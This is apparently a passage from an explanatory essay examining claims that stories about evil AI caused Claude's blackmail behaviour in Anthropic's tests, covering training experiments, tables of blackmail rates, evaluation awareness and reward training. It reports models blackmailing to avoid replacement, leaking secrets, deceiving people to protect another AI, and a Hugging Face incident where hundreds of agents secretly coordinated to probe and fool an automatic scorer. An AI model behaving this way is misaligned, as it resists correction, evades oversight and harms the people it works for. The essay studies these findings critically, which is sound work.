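To test whether stories could change the model's expectations, the researchers had a pretrained model write fiction about a superintelligent AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. They trained a model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chats, and compared it with one trained only on the chats. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less. The researchers hadn't aimed for stories about blackmail or stories that resembled the tests, so the model hadn't just memorised the right answer.

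That is a larger effect of fiction on a machine than anyone has measured in human viewers. But both models had already been pretrained on whatever their training text contained about HAL and Skynet. Nobody trained a version of Claude without the evil-AI stories to see whether it would still blackmail Kyle. Tice and colleagues came closer by filtering the pretraining text of much smaller models, but their filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, not just fiction.

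A cure can also work without reversing the cause. Good stories could improve a model whether it had learned to blackmail from crime novels or had worked the idea out from the emails.

The researchers could have learned more, at little expense, by training another copy of the model on 14 million tokens of stories about murderous AI, and a third on the same amount of fiction without machines. If bad stories cause blackmail, the copy trained on murderous AI should blackmail more than the one trained only on chats. It might not, since OpenAI's researchers found that documents about badly behaved AI did a model no harm in conversation tests and may even have helped a little.

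Larger collections of text had larger effects. A collection with many documents about the constitution and an emphasis on positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That drop came from the mixture, though people tend to quote it as evidence of the power of stories. In another experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories in which AI characters show good "mental health", such as by setting boundaries or coping with their own mistakes. Many were just about difficult conversations with users. Adding them to the other documents cut blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues think the psychological themes matter, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

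The most efficient material wasn't fiction in the usual sense. It consisted of conversations in which a user has an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to do more without human approval. Attacks are getting faster, but in 2019 an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to choose a number, says the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up their approval. (The engineer is invented, like Kyle, but nobody is trying to switch Claude off.)

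| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI refusing to misbehave in scenes like the tests | 30 million | 22% | 15% |
| Similar scenes, where the AI also explains its values | 85 million | 22% | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about the constitution, with some stories | over 300 million | over 60% | 25% |

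The first three rows average three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime), while the last covers only blackmail and started from a much higher rate, so the results don't show that advice is a hundred times as effective as stories. But 3 million tokens of advice that featured no rebellious machines nearly eliminated the behaviour.

The first row counts against the idea that models copy a script. If Claude blackmailed Kyle because AIs in stories do such things, about 10,000 examples of an AI choosing not to in a similar situation should have almost eliminated the behavior. They hardly helped until the researchers used responses that gave reasons. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. That fits somewhat better with a model that weighs its options than with one that copies what machines do in stories.

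Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, written for a general audience, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But the technical post says that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenes resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, yet in less familiar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. Opus 4.5's perfect score is therefore better evidence that Anthropic fixed the problem.

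In their post, Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why their methods work, that they tried them mostly on small and medium-sized models, and that other companies might get different results. They can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested.

### How "most likely" turned into a headline

The exaggeration began with Anthropic's announcement on X. The company said it believed the behaviour originally came from "internet text" in which AI is evil and cares about its own survival. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes more of the announcement, including the admission that post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. "Internet text" includes essays, forum arguments and news as well as science fiction. But the announcement presents the explanation as a finding,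 while the technical post offers it as a likely guess. In the version for general readers on its website, Anthropic blames pretraining and never mentions science fiction as a cause.

Reporters then combined the three. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) connects the statement on X with the sentence about science fiction. Euronews went further in its headline for Leistner's article, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, which attributes the claim to Anthropic but leaves out the doubt.

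The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) adds Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL to Anthropic's explanation, though Anthropic had mentioned neither. It also says the new training stories put AI characters in the same kind of predicament as Claude, which confuses them with the separate set of practice scenes. To its credit, the article explains how contrived the test was and expresses doubt that the explanation is complete.

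Elon Musk responded to the announcement by asking, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then suggested that he might share the blame (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Maybe me too’*). He was probably joking, but he had noticed what the headlines missed, that the public warnings about AI for which both men are known are "internet text" too. If such warnings taught Claude to blackmail, films like James Cameron's might not be to blame.

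Anthropic's reports are now part of that text too. The models that Kutasov and colleagues studied had finished pretraining before the company published the blackmail tests, so they couldn't have learned from them. Later models can be trained on the reports, including the details about Kyle.

### A goal can be enough

A science fiction writer commenting on Transformer's article about the dangers of AI reading science fiction objects that machines in stories and real AI systems both misbehave because it is reasonable given their goals. This is the argument that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. The models in the tests often wrote something very similar. One wrote that being decommissioned "would end my ability" to serve American interests, and that it therefore had to act.

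Anthropic's results allow a rough check, because the researchers also ran the scene without giving the models a goal. In that version, the emails say the replacement will have exactly the same priorities but perform better.

| Model | Blackmail with a goal and a threat of replacement | Blackmail with the threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
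| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |

Without a goal to protect, GPT-4.1 accepted replacement every time, much as the coffee argument predicts. Claude Opus 4's behavior is harder to explain this way, since a robot that only cares about coffee shouldn't resist if a better robot will fetch it. In some runs, models wrote that they couldn't verify that the replacement had the same priorities, which would still be a reason to resist. In others, they went straight to lines like "Self-preservation is critical", which could have come from a screenplay.

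The researchers also ran the opposite test, in which the model had a goal but faced no threat. The emails guaranteed that the model would stay in use, and a rival company that shared its goal asked for confidential blueprints. All 16 models leaked them at least some of the time, and GPT-4.1 leaked them in 99% of runs. The models can't have been protecting themselves, so the shutdown scene from *2001* doesn't explain the leaks.

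Goals explain other evidence less well. Rogelberg describes a working paper from two Californian universities in which seven models were given a task that would involve shutting down another AI, and all seven deceived people or disobeyed instructions to save it. An AI pursuing a goal has no obvious reason to protect another AI that isn't helping it reach that goal. Films often show machines siding with each other, as two do in *Colossus*. But people also write a great deal about loyalty to colleagues, so models could have learned this behavior without reading science fiction.

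Anthropic acknowledges that a model's written reasons may not be its real ones. A model imitating a scheming machine would probably write out the scheming too. Both explanations can also be true. A goal could give the model a reason to resist, and stories could make blackmail the option it comes up with.

### Whether the model was acting

Perhaps the test itself invites role play. A summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a view in which Claude is "something like a character in an AI-generated story". If so, a prompt with an affair, a deadline and a computer facing shutdown cues the model to play a particular character. This explanation overlaps with Anthropic's. In a more comforting version, the model detects that the scenario is fictional and would behave properly in a real office.

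Anthropic has some evidence against the comforting explanation that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail because it recognized the scenario as fiction. The researchers told the model to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use, and ran this 500 times. It blackmailed Kyle 55.1% of the time when it said the situation was real, but only 6.5% of the time when it said it was in a test. If the explanation were right, the model should have blackmailed him more often when it said it was in a test.

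This doesn't rule out role play. Characters in films think their situation is real, so a model absorbed in the part would say the same. Raising the question also made blackmail much less common. Anthropic's figures imply that Claude blackmailed in between 16% and 30% of all 500 runs, against 86% or more when nobody asked. Thinking about tests may have made the model less absorbed in the story, or reminded it that somebody might be watching.

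If it was a reminder, the perfect scores of later models are less reassuring. Transformer reports that in some evaluations Claude Sonnet 4 inferred less than 10% of the time that it was being tested, while Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it over 80% of the time. A model may behave well in the Kyle scene only because it recognises the scene as a test.

### Turner's doubts, and the role of rewards

Alexander Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher who called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical", thinks the mechanism is probably real and would matter a great deal if confirmed. He said this before Anthropic published its explanation. He suspects the mechanism because the misbehaviour of real models closely matches what people had predicted in blog posts and research papers. Those predictions may simply have been right, they may have caused the behaviour they described, or researchers may mainly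 find the behaviour they look for.

The last possibility clearly applies to the blackmail tests. People had predicted for years that an AI would resist being shut down, and Anthropic's researchers adjusted a scene until their models did. This makes the resemblance to *2001* much less surprising, though it doesn't make the result false. We also can't infer from the resemblance whether the film had any influence.

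Researchers have also found failures that are less like film plots. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers.

Some of this may come from rewards. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding them for completing tasks. If a model gets the same reward whether it finishes a job honestly or dishonestly, the training doesn't favor honesty, and the model could learn to treat a rule, or a person with an off switch, as an obstacle. The AI Futures Project also puts more weight on this later training than on pretraining. Anthropic's experiments don't settle the question, because the reward training they examined was aimed at harmlessness.

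### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence about how rewards affect models than about how stories do. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents (models that act on their own) could exploit weaknesses in software, not staging a scene to provoke a rebellion, and some of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

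METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to cheat but wrongly believed the scorer would catch them, so they looked for clues about how to fool it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents also cited this motive most often in their written reasoning.

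Some of these agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted, whereas the computer in a machine-revolt plot usually fights to stay on. They put a lot of effort into deceiving the scorer but seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. They were trying to find out how they would be scored, much as students try to find out what will be on an exam, but they did it illegally and on an enormous scale.

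That looks like the result of training that mainly rewards the score. Greenblatt mentions that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If those boards helped them score better, training would have strengthened the habit. But METR didn't investigate the training, so this is a guess. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to check whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular rounds of reward training.

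Stories could still have affected how the agents acted. One agent responded to the discovery of the message board with "OH MY GOD!", and hundreds of machines organising in secret resembles the plot of a film. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI systems to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they may have missed other motives.

If rewards were the main cause, better stories would probably not have prevented the attack. Kutasov and colleagues had written in May that they didn't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages cheating.
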